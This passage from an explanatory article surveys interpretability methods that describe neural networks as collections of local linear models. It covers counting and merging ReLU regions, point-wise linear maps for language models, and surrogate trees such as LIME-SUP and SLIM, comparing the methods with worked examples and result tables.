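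There is no known efficient way to count the regions exactly either. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that exact counting is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most of the six definitions of a region that the paper compares. The definitions can give different counts because neighbouring activation patterns can share one linear model. For instance, if every unit in some layer is off, the output is constant, whatever the units in earlier layers do. Hanin and Rolnick show that such coincidences are rare in generic networks, so the counts are usually close.

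### Listing every region of a small network

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, did list every region, for networks small enough to allow it. Their algorithm works through the layers, tries each combination of on and off, and uses linear programs to discard combinations that no input can produce. Without the discarding it would return 3 × 2^N regions for a network with one output. (The 3 is there because their output unit cuts values off at 0 and 1.)

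They ran the algorithm on 1,100 untrained networks with random weights and features between 0 and 1. Each hidden layer had as many units as there were features. These are the largest counts they report:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer, and features | Hidden units | Most regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 1,852 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 446 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 228 |

When both had 50 units, the wider networks reached eight times as many regions as the deeper ones. But the wider networks also had twice as many features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width and depth. For 50 units in a single layer, the classical formula gives 2.4 million regions with 5 features and 13 billion with 10, so the extra features alone could explain the gap.

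The measured counts are also far below those numbers, partly because Preto and Finger counted only regions inside the unit cube. Another likely reason is that their random weights averaged 0.5 instead of zero, which tends to leave units in the deeper layers on for every input. Even with counts this low, they expect problems applying the approach to networks of realistic size.

### Counts late in training

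*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped considerably in the last phase of training, while the network became more robust to adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). This is compatible with the stable counts on MNIST, because those covered whole planes and a fairly short training run.

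If this holds generally, long training could make the exact explanation easier to use, because each input could change more before its coefficients did. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that training settings also affect the number and size of regions. The paper tries to reduce the number of regions, because they make it harder to optimise over a network's inputs.

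The same paper cites a warning that raw counts can overstate how nonlinear a network is. Two adjacent regions with coefficients of 2.00 and 2.01 count as two, although treating them as one would lose almost nothing. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) therefore also describes each region by its volume, eccentricity and number of boundaries.

### Regions that contain data

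Most regions don't matter for explaining a network on real cases, because no case ever falls in them. Like OpenBox, the unwrapping procedure of Sudjianto and colleagues therefore records only the regions that contain training examples, so there are never more local linear models than training examples.

They unwrapped four networks. One learned a wave with one feature, one learned to separate two noisy concentric circles, one predicted Boston house prices, and one predicted credit outcomes from data released by the company FICO. The "single layer" column gives the classical formula for the same number of units, as a rough guide to how many regions exist:

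| Data set | Features | Hidden units | Regions, single layer | Training examples | Regions with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 160 | 161 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Circles | 2 | 160 | 12,881 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Boston houses | 13 | 40 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 404 | 155 |
| FICO credit | 35 | 160 | 3 × 10³⁵ | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

On the credit data, nearly every customer is alone in their region. Listing all of the network's regions is impossible, and a list of only those that contain customers is still useless because it is nearly as long as the customer file.

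Many of the regions that do contain data contain very little. For the Boston houses, 52.9% of the 155 regions hold a single house. For the two classification problems, Sudjianto and colleagues instead count regions whose training examples, whether one or several, all belong to one class. These make up 84.9% of the regions for the circles and 98.2% for the credit data, so only about 130 credit regions contain both kinds of customer.

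They call the linear models of such small regions unreliable. The coefficients still describe the network exactly, but a single example is not enough to tell whether the slope around it is right. A coefficient there may therefore depend more on how training happened to go than on any pattern in the data.

They also applied each region's linear model to all of the training data, and the results differed sharply between data sets. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the circles, the models of the five largest regions had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.92 on the data in their own regions and about 0.50 on all of the data, which makes sense because each region covers a short stretch of a curved boundary. For the credit data, several models did better on all customers than on those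 in their own regions, and their coefficients were similar, so thousands of regions apparently had much the same linear model.

### Merging regions

If regions repeat each other, one can try to combine them. Sudjianto and colleagues do this in several steps:

1. They represent each region by the average of its training examples and link it to its nearest neighbours.
2. They repeatedly join linked regions whose coefficients and intercepts are closest, until a chosen number of clusters remains (at most 20 in their search).
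3. They add any cluster below a minimum size, such as 30 examples, to the nearest large one.
4. They fit a new linear or logistic regression to the true labels in each cluster.

Before merging, the coefficients reproduce the network, but afterwards they come from ordinary regressions on the data, and the network determines only the grouping.

Flattening goes further and builds a new network with a single hidden layer, which has one unit for each merged region. The merged coefficients and intercepts become the units' starting weights, a regression sets the output weights, and a short round of training adjusts all the weights. Each unit is active across half of the input space, so several of the merged linear models contribute to the output for any given input.

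These are the average test results over 100 repetitions. For the wave and the houses the numbers are mean squared errors, where lower is better, and for the circles and the credit data they are AUCs:

| Data set | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Same small network, random start | Merged regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 0.3351 | 10.3 |
| Circles (AUC) | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 0.8845 | 0.8280 | 9.4 |
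| Boston houses (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 0.7962 | 0.7545 | 1.6 |

Sudjianto and colleagues describe the merged models as close to the original networks in performance, which is fair for the housing and credit data. But the error rises by about half on the wave data, and the AUC falls by more than four points on the circles data, so merging hurts performance when the true relationship is curved. The small network with a random start does worse than the flattened one on all four datasets, which suggests that the merged coefficients are a good starting point for training.

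On the credit data, one or two regressions do as well as a network with 7,423 occupied regions, and Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the deep network was overcomplicated for this data set. But these figures all measure accuracy, and the paper doesn't report the merged models' fidelity to the network. Two models with an AUC of 0.80 can disagree about many individual customers. If a bank used the network to refuse a customer, it would need to check that the regression agrees about that customer before using the regression's coefficients to justify the refusal.

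Another weakness of merging is that it gives the reader a handful of readable linear models but no readable rule for choosing between them. Each merged region is a union of many small polytopes, and to find which merged region contains an input, one runs the original network and looks up the activation pattern in a table.

### A home-lending example

The paper's case study predicts which home loans will default. The network has two hidden layers of five units, and its training loans fall into 62 regions, 14 of which hold a single loan or a single class. Merging reduces the 62 to three:

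| Merged region | Loans | Share that defaulted | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5,602 | 46.0% | credit score, size of the loan relative to the house's value |
| Mostly defaults | 747 | 90.4% | whether the borrower is currently behind on payments |
| Mostly repaid | 219 | 14.6% | whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis |

This is close to what a lender would want, because it shows that different things matter for different borrowers. However, some overfitting seems likely in the smallest region's regression, even with a penalty on large coefficients. It has an AUC of 0.987 on its 219 training loans, but only about 32 of them defaulted, and the data set has 55 predictors.

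The overall test AUC was 0.8316 for the network, 0.8388 after merging and 0.8368 after flattening. But the paper elsewhere gives the network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would mean that merging made the predictions slightly worse. The case study is therefore better evidence that merging does little harm here than that it improves the predictions.

### Exact flattening

Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, prove that every deep ReLU network has an exact equivalent with three hidden layers. The first layer checks the input against every inequality that bounds a region. For each region, the second layer adds up the amounts by which the input violates its inequalities, and this total is zero only inside the region. The third layer computes every region's linear model and subtracts infinity times that region's total, so that only the model for the input's own region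 contributes to the output.

The construction uses a weight that is actually infinite. An input just outside a region can violate the region's inequalities by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite weight would always be large enough.

For a network with n features, m outputs, p regions and k inequalities, the widest layer has at most

$$\max(2n + k,\ 2n + p,\ 2pm)$$

units. The four-triangle network has two features, one output, four regions and four inequalities (one for each side of its two boundaries), so its single layer of two hidden units turns into three layers of eight. The result is transparent in the sense that every region and every linear model is written out in the weights. But this only moves the problem, because the width grows with the number of regions, and for a network like the one for the credit data this number is astronomical.

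### Why most modern networks have no exact regions

All of this relies on ReLU being made of straight pieces, but large language models mostly use components that aren't. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through many layers. Three common operations in those layers are curved.

Smooth activation functions take the place of ReLU. Swish, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with the input:

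$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Its slope changes continuously, so no interval is short enough for it to be exactly linear.

Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors called values. A softmax computes the weights from products of other vectors. The weights and the values both depend on the input, so the output contains products of input-dependent quantities.

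Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the result essentially unchanged, whereas with a linear map the result would double.

A network that uses these operations has no finite set of activation patterns to record, and in general it is not exactly linear on any region, however small.

### A linear map for a single input

There is a way to get an exact linear formula anyway, if one gives up the region. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a language model on a piece of text and then freezes the input-dependent parts at the values they had on that text. In Swish he freezes the multiplier, in attention the softmax weights, and in normalisation the divisor. What remains is multiplication by constants. The models he uses have no added constants in their linear layers, so the formula needs no intercept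 either. The model's output vector y is then

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

where xᵢ is the vector of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix of coefficients, which he calls the detached Jacobian.

He tested this on several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. At standard numerical precision, the reconstruction error was about a millionth of the variation in the output. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output.

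In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the vectors have 3,072 entries, so each token has a matrix of more than nine million coefficients. Golden breaks the matrices down into their strongest directions and translates these back into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "most". He also finds that a few directions account for most of each matrix, so the useful part of the map may be much smaller than the whole.

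Golden's map is valid only at the text for which he computed it. He says that the function is not piecewise linear and that the matrices can be extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this may matter less for language models because real text uses only the vectors of actual tokens. That is true, but replacing even one word produces a new input with new matrices, so we can't use the old ones to predict how the output would change.

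The frozen coefficients also divide up the output at only one point, and unlike the coefficients of a ReLU region, they don't give the change in output per unit of a feature. Take Swish at x = 2, where the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the multiplier gives 0.881x, which is exact at that point. If x rises to 2.1, this formula predicts an increase of 0.088, but the actual increase is 0.109 because the multiplier rises too. The ordinary slope at x = 2 is 1.091, which predicts the change almost exactly.

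The linear formulas also depend on what one decides to freeze. Suppose part of a network multiplies two inputs, a = 3 and b = 4, to get 12. Freezing a gives the formula 3b, which attributes the whole output to b, while freezing b gives 4a, which attributes it all to a. Both formulas give exactly 12. The same choice arises in Llama, whose activation function multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden freezes one of them. There is no such choice in a ReLU region, because only one linear formula matches the output at every point of the region.

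Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, call these maps "point-wise" linear to distinguish them from piecewise linear ones. For their work in biology, they use ReLU networks without added constants. These networks still have regions, and their frozen coefficients equal their ordinary gradients. In a test on simulated genetic data, averaging the coefficients over all test points recovered the separate gene effects built into the simulation.

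### Layers made of gated linear maps

Another option is to replace the curved part of a language model with something closer to a set of local linear models. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, trained such a replacement for one type of layer in Anthropic's models. Its formula is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Each term t has a gate φ, which depends on a weighted sum of the layer's input, and a matrix UₜVₜ, which transforms the input when the gate is open. Training pushes most gates to stay closed on any given input. The conditions for opening overlap, so several gates can be open at once, and their outputs add up.

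If each gate were either fully open or fully closed, inputs with the same open gates would form a region, and the region's linear model would be the sum of the matrices whose gates are open. If an open gate's strength also varies with the input, the output is a curved function of the input even while the same gates stay open.

The replacement approximates the outputs of a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared it with transcoders, an earlier kind of replacement in which each active feature can only add a fixed direction to the output. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders that had the same number of active components and were trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

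They also compared slopes, which are more relevant to coefficients because a surrogate can match a layer's outputs and still respond differently when the input changes. On a smaller model, the mixtures' slopes matched the original layer's considerably better than the transcoders' did.

Readability is less settled. It is often clear what opens a gate (one opens on Spanish text, for instance), but it is harder to work out what the matrix then does to the input. Lindsey and colleagues, who call the work preliminary, had more success when they traced how particular features pass through a transform. Even then, some transforms looked redundant, such as a "France" transform that maps a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

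## How is a small set of regions found from inputs and predictions?

A network can have too many exact regions for a person to read, and a network with curved units has none. In both cases we can train a surrogate with a few regions, each with a linear model that approximates the network's outputs. Such surrogates work for any model, and most published tests have been on ensembles of decision trees rather than networks.

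### Growing a tree with linear leaves

The most direct method is a decision tree with a linear model in every leaf. Each leaf is a region, and the splits above it describe that region in words, such as "area at most 50 and no garden". Together, the leaves partition the input space.

Growing the tree means repeating one step. Take the house-price network with one ReLU unit, which gives a price of 150,000 up to 50 square metres and adds 2,000 for each square metre after that. Here are its outputs for six houses, in thousands:

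| Area (m²) | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's price | 150 | 150 | 150 | 160 | 180 | 200 |

The algorithm first fits one linear model to all six outputs. Least squares gives 115 + 1 × area, with a sum of squared errors of 400. It then tries each threshold that leaves at least two houses on either side, fits a new linear model on each side, and adds up the errors:

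| Threshold between | Error on the left | Error on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 45 m² | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 and 55 m² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 and 65 m² | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The middle split has the lowest total, so the tree keeps it. The left leaf holds the constant 150 and the right leaf holds 50 + 2 × area, which are the network's local linear models. A tree with a constant in each leaf would split between 55 and 65, with an error of 275, and would need more leaves to follow the slope.

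The six houses don't determine where the boundary lies between 45 and 55 square metres. The midpoint, 50, happens to be correct in this example, but with a threshold of 46 the tree would predict a price of 146,000 instead of 150,000 for a house of 48 square metres.

With several features, the algorithm tries thresholds on all of them and then repeats the step inside each new region. It stops at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of inputs per leaf, or when the best split barely lowers the error. Many versions first grow an overly large tree and then prune the splits that contribute little.

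Splits are most useful for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If a garden adds 15,000 to the price of a house in the country and 40,000 to the price of one in town, a single linear model has only one coefficient for the garden, while a split on location allows a separate coefficient for each.

The search can be slow. With 100 features and 50 thresholds for each, a single split has 5,000 candidates and needs 10,000 regressions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, avoid most of the work by sorting each feature's values into bins. Linear regression needs the data only in the form of certain sums, so the algorithm computes these once per bin and adds them up for each threshold. The coefficients on the left side L of a split are

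$$\beta_L = \Big(\sum_{k \in L} X_k^\top X_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_{k \in L} X_k^\top \hat y_k$$

where the matrix Xₖ holds the inputs in bin k, one per row, and ŷₖ holds the model's outputs for them. When there are many more inputs than features, this cuts the computation by a factor of roughly the number of bins.

### Why clusters of inputs make poor regions

A simpler idea is to group similar inputs first, then fit the linear models. K-LIME, a variant of LIME from the company H2O, groups them with k-means clustering. K-means places K centres among the inputs, then alternates between assigning each input to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its inputs, until nothing changes. K-LIME then fits a linear model to the predictions in each cluster. According to *MeLIME* (2020), K-LIME chooses the K that gives the highest R² over all the local models.

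K-means can choose poor regions because it doesn't use the predictions. If we add three houses of 125, 135 and 145 square metres to the six above, k-means with two clusters separates the six smaller houses from the three larger ones, because the gap in the areas lies between them. The network's slope changes at 50, in the middle of the first cluster, so the linear model there still has an error of 400. A tree would again split between 45 and 55 and have no error.

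Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, add the practical objection that different starting centres can give different clusters. They also object that each boundary depends on distances involving all the features, which people at a bank find less natural than conditions on single features.

Their own method, LIME-SUP, comes in two versions. LIME-SUP-R fits a tree with linear leaves to the model's outputs, as in the worked example. LIME-SUP-D fits an ordinary tree to the model's derivatives, so each leaf groups inputs with similar slopes and stores the average slopes. It first multiplies each derivative by its feature's standard deviation so that the choice of units doesn't affect the splits.

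For a ReLU network, those derivatives are the exact coefficients of the linear model in each input's region. LIME-SUP-D would therefore group exact regions with similar linear models, much as the merging procedure of Sudjianto and colleagues does, but its tree also gives a readable rule for each group. Hu and colleagues didn't test this on a trained ReLU classifier. They explained gradient boosting models, which add up many small trees and so have stepped outputs without useful derivatives. To get derivatives, they trained a neural network to imitate the boosting model and differentiated the network.

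Their simulated data had six features and a yes-or-no outcome whose log-odds were

$$-1 + 0.5x_1 + 1.5\max(0,\, x_2 - 1) - 0.5x_3^2 + 0.5x_4(x_5 + x_6)$$

The LIME-SUP-R tree split first on x₃ near 0, where the quadratic term changes direction, then on x₄, which interacts with two other features, and then on x₂. In its eight leaves, the coefficient of x₁ stayed close to the true value of 0.5, and the coefficient of x₂ was close to either 0 or 1.5. In the k-means clusters, only the coefficient of x₁ made sense. The simulated inputs came from a single bell-shaped distribution, so they had no real clusters.

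These are the fidelity R² values on test data. Within each row, all methods used the same number of regions:

| Data | Regions | LIME-SUP-R | LIME-SUP-D | Best k-means version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 8 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Personal loans | at most 16 | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 |
| Home loans | 8 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.962 |

On the simulated data, a single linear model reached only 0.27, so even badly placed regions help a lot. On the home loan data, which has seven features, the clusters did almost as well as the trees, perhaps because the model was nearly linear there. Hu and colleagues wrote their own version of K-LIME and fixed its number of clusters to match the tree, so the comparison is a fair test of the two ways to draw regions, but not of H2O's product, which sets that number automatically.

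### Curves in the leaves

A tree with linear leaves needs extra splits to approximate a curved effect. In 2020, the same group at the bank Wells Fargo presented SLIM (Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models), in which each leaf can be a sum of curves, one per feature. The splits can then be used to capture interactions between features.

A public data set on hourly bike rentals shows the benefit. Hu and colleagues trained XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on about two thirds of some 17,000 hours and fitted SLIM to its predictions. After pruning, three leaves remained:

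- weekends and holidays
- working days below about 16 °C
- working days above about 16 °C

The first split separates working days from other days because the hour affects rentals so differently in the two groups. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and between 10 am and 4 pm on other days. On test data, the fidelity R² was 0.986, and the accuracy R² was 0.914 for SLIM and 0.928 for XGBoost.

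On one million mortgages, test fidelity was 0.967, and SLIM and XGBoost both had a test AUC of 0.805. The first split separated borrowers behind on their payments from the rest, mainly because credit score and loan size relative to house value affect the two groups differently.

There are only three leaves for the bike data, but a reader gets a set of graphs for each one instead of a short formula. The leaves use curves rather than one coefficient per feature. Each curve consists of straight pieces that join at up to 25 points, so the slope for temperature depends on the temperature.

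Herbinger and Dandl measured the trade-off on a simulated function with curved effects and interactions. To reach an R² of about 0.9, SLIM needed 19.8 leaves on average with linear models in its leaves and 1.9 with smooth curves. With linear models, 61% of the splits used features that had a curved effect but no interaction.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of leaf can give quite different predictions for two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary, because the predictions of neighbouring leaves need not match there. The exact linear models of a ReLU network always match at their boundaries, so a jump between two leaves is an error of the surrogate and not evidence of a jump in the network.

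### Would another sample give the same tree?

Small changes in the data can change a decision tree a lot. Hu and colleagues expect surrogate trees to be more stable than ordinary ones, because a model's predictions contain less random noise than the true labels. Herbinger and Dandl compared the fidelity, size and stability of surrogate trees grown by four algorithms.

SLIM tries every threshold on every feature, which tends to favour features with many possible thresholds. GUIDE, MOB and CTree avoid this by first choosing a feature with a statistical test and then searching for a threshold on it. GUIDE tests whether the leaf's linear model predicts too high for some values of a feature and too low for others. MOB and CTree test, in different ways, whether the model's coefficients would change with the feature.

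The comparison used three simulated functions. In one, the slope of x₂ changes gradually with x₃:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$$

In another, the slope of x₂ jumps, depending on a yes-or-no feature x₃ and on whether x₁ is above its average, so four linear regions describe the function exactly. The last function mixes gradual changes and jumps. For each function, Herbinger and Dandl drew 100 samples of 1,000 training inputs, trained XGBoost on each, and fitted trees with linear leaves to its predictions. The table gives the average number of leaves and the average fidelity R² on test data:

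| Algorithm | Gradual change | Jumps | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.8 leaves, 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.5 leaves, 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 leaves, 0.991 | 14.6 leaves, 0.977 | 14.9 leaves, 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 leaves, 0.990 | 13.5 leaves, 0.956 | 15.1 leaves, 0.974 |

In the column for jumps, SLIM and GUIDE split on x₁ and x₃ and ended with four leaves in every run. MOB made 86% of its splits on x₂ and CTree made 98%, although the slope in x₂ depends on other features. Someone reading a CTree surrogate would see a dozen bands of x₂ that don't exist in the function, and couldn't detect the error from the fidelity of 0.956.

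The ranking on stability was nearly the reverse. For the function with gradual change, SLIM produced 2 to 14 leaves when it required each split to lower the error by at least 10%, while MOB produced 9 to 15 at its own middle setting. A gradual change has no natural boundaries, so small differences between samples determine whether another split passes SLIM's threshold.

Herbinger and Dandl also compared where the boundaries fell, using the Rand index, the share of all pairs of inputs that both trees put in one region or both trees separate. Among trees with equal numbers of leaves, MOB and CTree were on average more stable on the mixed function. On the gradual one, they were more stable only when the trees were small.

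The index is hard to compare between small and large trees because it rises with the number of leaves whether or not the trees agree. Two unrelated partitions would score about 0.5 if each had two equal regions, but about 0.87 if each had 14, because both partitions would then separate most pairs. The index also ignores the coefficients.

Another test supports the idea that predictions are steadier targets than labels. Herbinger and Dandl added features that had no effect and repeated the experiment 250 times. When trained on the true outcomes, 7% of SLIM trees and 10% of GUIDE trees split on one of these features. None did when trained on the predictions of a fitted regression model. But that model had been given the right terms in advance. If a network had learned some of the noise, its predictions would pass that noise on to the tree.

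The largest recent comparison, in *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 methods for explaining random forests, which average many decision trees. It uses 67 real or benchmark data sets and 11 simulations. For numerical outcomes, SLIM was the best general choice for matching the forest's predictions. Where one linear model for the whole input space did about as well, Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend it as the simpler explanation.

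They also checked whether a surrogate uses the same features as the forest, and other methods did better than SLIM on this test. They conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest. The CTree result above supports the same conclusion. Neither comparison included a neural network, so the evidence that these trees suit networks is indirect.

### Choosing a few local models out of many

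Another approach starts from explanations of single predictions, such as LIME's, and keeps only a few of them. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, noticed that a linear model fitted around one input often works well for many others. Their procedure generates a few hundred local models, records the loss of every model on every input, and keeps a small set S that works best across the data.

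"Best" can mean two things. Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one model in S has a loss within a tolerance ε, and the average loss counts the best available model for each input:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\Big|\big\{j : \min_{i \in S} \ell_{ij} \le \varepsilon\big\}\Big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} \ell_{ij}$$

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the loss of local model i on input j, measured against the black box's prediction. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that the best compromise was a balanced objective, which gives equal weight to coverage and the relative reduction in loss.

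Checking every possible set would take too long, so a greedy algorithm adds whichever model improves the objective most until it has k models. For coverage, a classical theorem guarantees at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible value, which is 67% for five models. In the experiments, the greedy sets came close to the optimum.

For the original six houses, the exact local models are "150" for the three smaller ones and "50 + 2 × area" for the three larger ones. With a tolerance of 10,000 in the price, each model covers four houses. Together they cover all six, so these two models can replace the six without any loss.

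A weakness of coverage is that it can count an input as explained by a model whose coefficients differ from the network's. In the same example, the constant model's prediction for the house of 55 square metres is off by exactly 10,000, which is within the tolerance. Coverage therefore counts the house as explained even if S contains only this model, although its coefficient for area is 0 and the network's is 2,000.

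The tests used 12 data sets, four of them with neural networks as the black box. In the examples shown in the main paper, five models had roughly the same test fidelity as 500 models, and sometimes higher, while using more than five added little. In one application, four logistic regressions summarised 500 explanations of a random forest that classifies particle jets. Their coefficients were consistent with the physics, for instance in treating wide jets as evidence for a gluon.

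ExplainReduce doesn't provide a readable region for each model. During selection, every input gets the model with the lowest loss on it, which requires knowing the black box's prediction. For a new input, the procedure finds the nearest training input and uses its model. A region is then a collection of neighbourhoods around training inputs, and Seppäläinen and colleagues say their main limitation is that the method doesn't account for where the inputs lie.

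On census income data, with a neural network as the black box, a single linear model had a lower test loss than even the full sets of local models. The local models had a lower loss on the training data, where the model for each person is chosen by its loss. The most likely cause is the nearest-neighbour step, which seems to have often given new people the wrong local model.

### UMNAI's patented procedure

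UMNAI, a company in Malta, holds US patent 11,295,199 on a procedure that combines several of these steps. Dalli and Pirrone (2022), in *XAI and XNN Conversion*, call it an induction method. It treats the existing model as a black box and works as follows:

1. Take training data, synthetic data or both, and add perturbed copies, for example with random noise.
2. Run the black box on all of these inputs and record its outputs.
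3. Use the inputs and outputs to find a hierarchy of regions, each with a rule such as "x > 10 and y ≤ 15".
4. Inside each region, perturb the inputs again and run the black box on the new points.
5. Transform the features, for example by adding squares and products.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs in each region and extract its coefficients.

The result is a list of rules, each with its own formula. For a classifier, a softmax or sigmoid function turns the formula's output into probabilities. The regions may overlap. When they do, either a priority function picks one or a different function combines them. Dalli and Pirrone also describe how to turn the rules into what they call an explainable neural network, in which one part selects the region and another computes the linear models.

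Like TREPAN's queries, the second round of perturbation gives small regions enough points for a fit. It can also distort the fit by adding points from outside the region. For example, the network's slope is zero in the region with the houses of 25, 35 and 45 square metres. Adding perturbed copies of 15 and 55 square metres raises the fitted slope from 0 to 200 per square metre, because the copy of 55 lies beyond the region's boundary at 50. The patent's formulas combine the original and perturbed points without removing those that cross a boundary, though an implementation could easily add that step.

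The transformations change what the coefficients mean. Dalli and Pirrone propose scoring features by their coefficients. But if a region's formula is β₁x + β₂x² + β₃xy, one more unit of x changes the output by roughly β₁ + 2β₂x + β₃y, so no single coefficient gives the effect of x.

How well the regions fit depends mostly on step 3, for which the patent allows many methods, including k-means, density-based clustering, and methods based on entropy or mutual information. K-LIME's results suggest that the choice of method could make a large difference, although the patented step can also use the outputs, which K-LIME ignores when it forms clusters.

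Dalli and Pirrone write that the extracted model can keep a high level of accuracy and that "there may be no performance loss". These are a company's claims about its own invention. The description of the procedure includes no experiment or fidelity measurement to support them, and a patent doesn't require either. For a ReLU network, a lossless result is possible if the procedure happens to recover every exact region, but using a handful of fitted linear models will normally cause some loss.

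## How can the network's own activations define the regions?

The trees and clusters described so far use only inputs and predictions. Someone with access to the network's internals can also use each input's activation pattern, which determines the linear map the network applies to that input. Grouping inputs by activation pattern brings together those that go through the same or similar maps, even if they lie far apart in the input space.

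### Similar patterns, similar coefficients

In a network with one hidden layer, unit j has weights wⱼ on the features, and its output enters the prediction with weight aⱼ. Let sⱼ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The coefficients in the region with pattern s are then

$$\beta(s) = \sum_j s_j\, a_j\, w_j$$

Each unit that is on adds a fixed term to the region's coefficients. If two patterns differ in three units, their coefficients differ by three terms, however many units the network has. In the four-triangle network, the sum unit's term is (2, 2) and the difference unit's term is (−1, 1). Both units are on in the right triangle, so its coefficients are (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3).

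The number of units that differ between two regions is only a rough guide to how much their linear models differ. Switching off the sum unit changes the coefficients twice as much as switching off the difference unit, but each counts as one difference. The count is an even rougher guide in deeper networks, because a first-layer unit affects the output through all the later masks.

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs by exactly which hidden units are on. They trained a network with six hidden units on ten yes-or-no features. The correct answer was "yes" if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ false. With a penalty on unit activity during training, the network produced three groups. One contained the cases that satisfy the first condition and had a zero coefficient for v₂, while another contained the cases that satisfy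 the second and had a zero coefficient for v₁. In the third, every unit was off and the answer was always "no", so all the coefficients were zero and only the region's boundaries could explain the answer.

Without the penalty, the same network split into eight groups, one for each combination of the three relevant features. Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that the number of groups can become large. For simple networks trained on the MNIST digits, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that fewer than 1% of the inputs share a region. It therefore applies k-means to the coefficients and tests how well the cluster centres reproduce the network.

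### The mixture of linear models

Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, cluster the numbers that the hidden units output, so their method also works for networks with smooth units. It has five steps:

1. At each hidden layer, they cluster the layer's outputs for all training inputs by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.
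2. They put inputs into the same cell if the inputs share a cluster at every layer. With three layers and 100 clusters per layer there could be a million cells, but most are empty.
3. They fit a linear model in each cell, using the true labels of the cell's training inputs and the network's predictions for 100 artificial inputs near the cell's average.
4. They merge cells whose linear models make similar predictions and fit a new linear model in each merged region.
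5. They describe each region by Gaussian distributions over the original features, which give the weights for averaging the local linear models on a new input.

For numerical outputs, the distance between cells s and t in step 4 is

$$d_{st} = \frac{1}{|V_s| + |V_t|} \sum_{v \in V_s \cup V_t} \left(m_s(v) - m_t(v)\right)^2$$

where V is a cell's set of real and artificial inputs and m is its linear model. This differs from merging by coefficients, as Sudjianto and colleagues do. If two features nearly always rise together, one model can put all the weight on the first and another can put it all on the second, and their predictions will still be almost the same. Merging the two cells then costs little accuracy but hides the difference between the coefficients.

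These are the test results, with the number of cells or regions in brackets. The first two rows give root-mean-square errors and the others AUCs:

| Data set | Network | Cells | Merged regions | One linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 47.6 | 60.9 (1,712) | 66.7 (150) | 140.3 |
| California housing (error) | 0.517 | 0.570 (64) | 0.584 (30) | 0.727 |
| Kidney cancer (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.891 (12) | 0.891 (10) | 0.888 |
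| Melanoma (AUC) | 0.777 | 0.728 (77) | 0.742 (10) | 0.702 |
| Parkinson's disease (AUC) | 0.833 | 0.860 (52) | 0.851 (3) | 0.789 |

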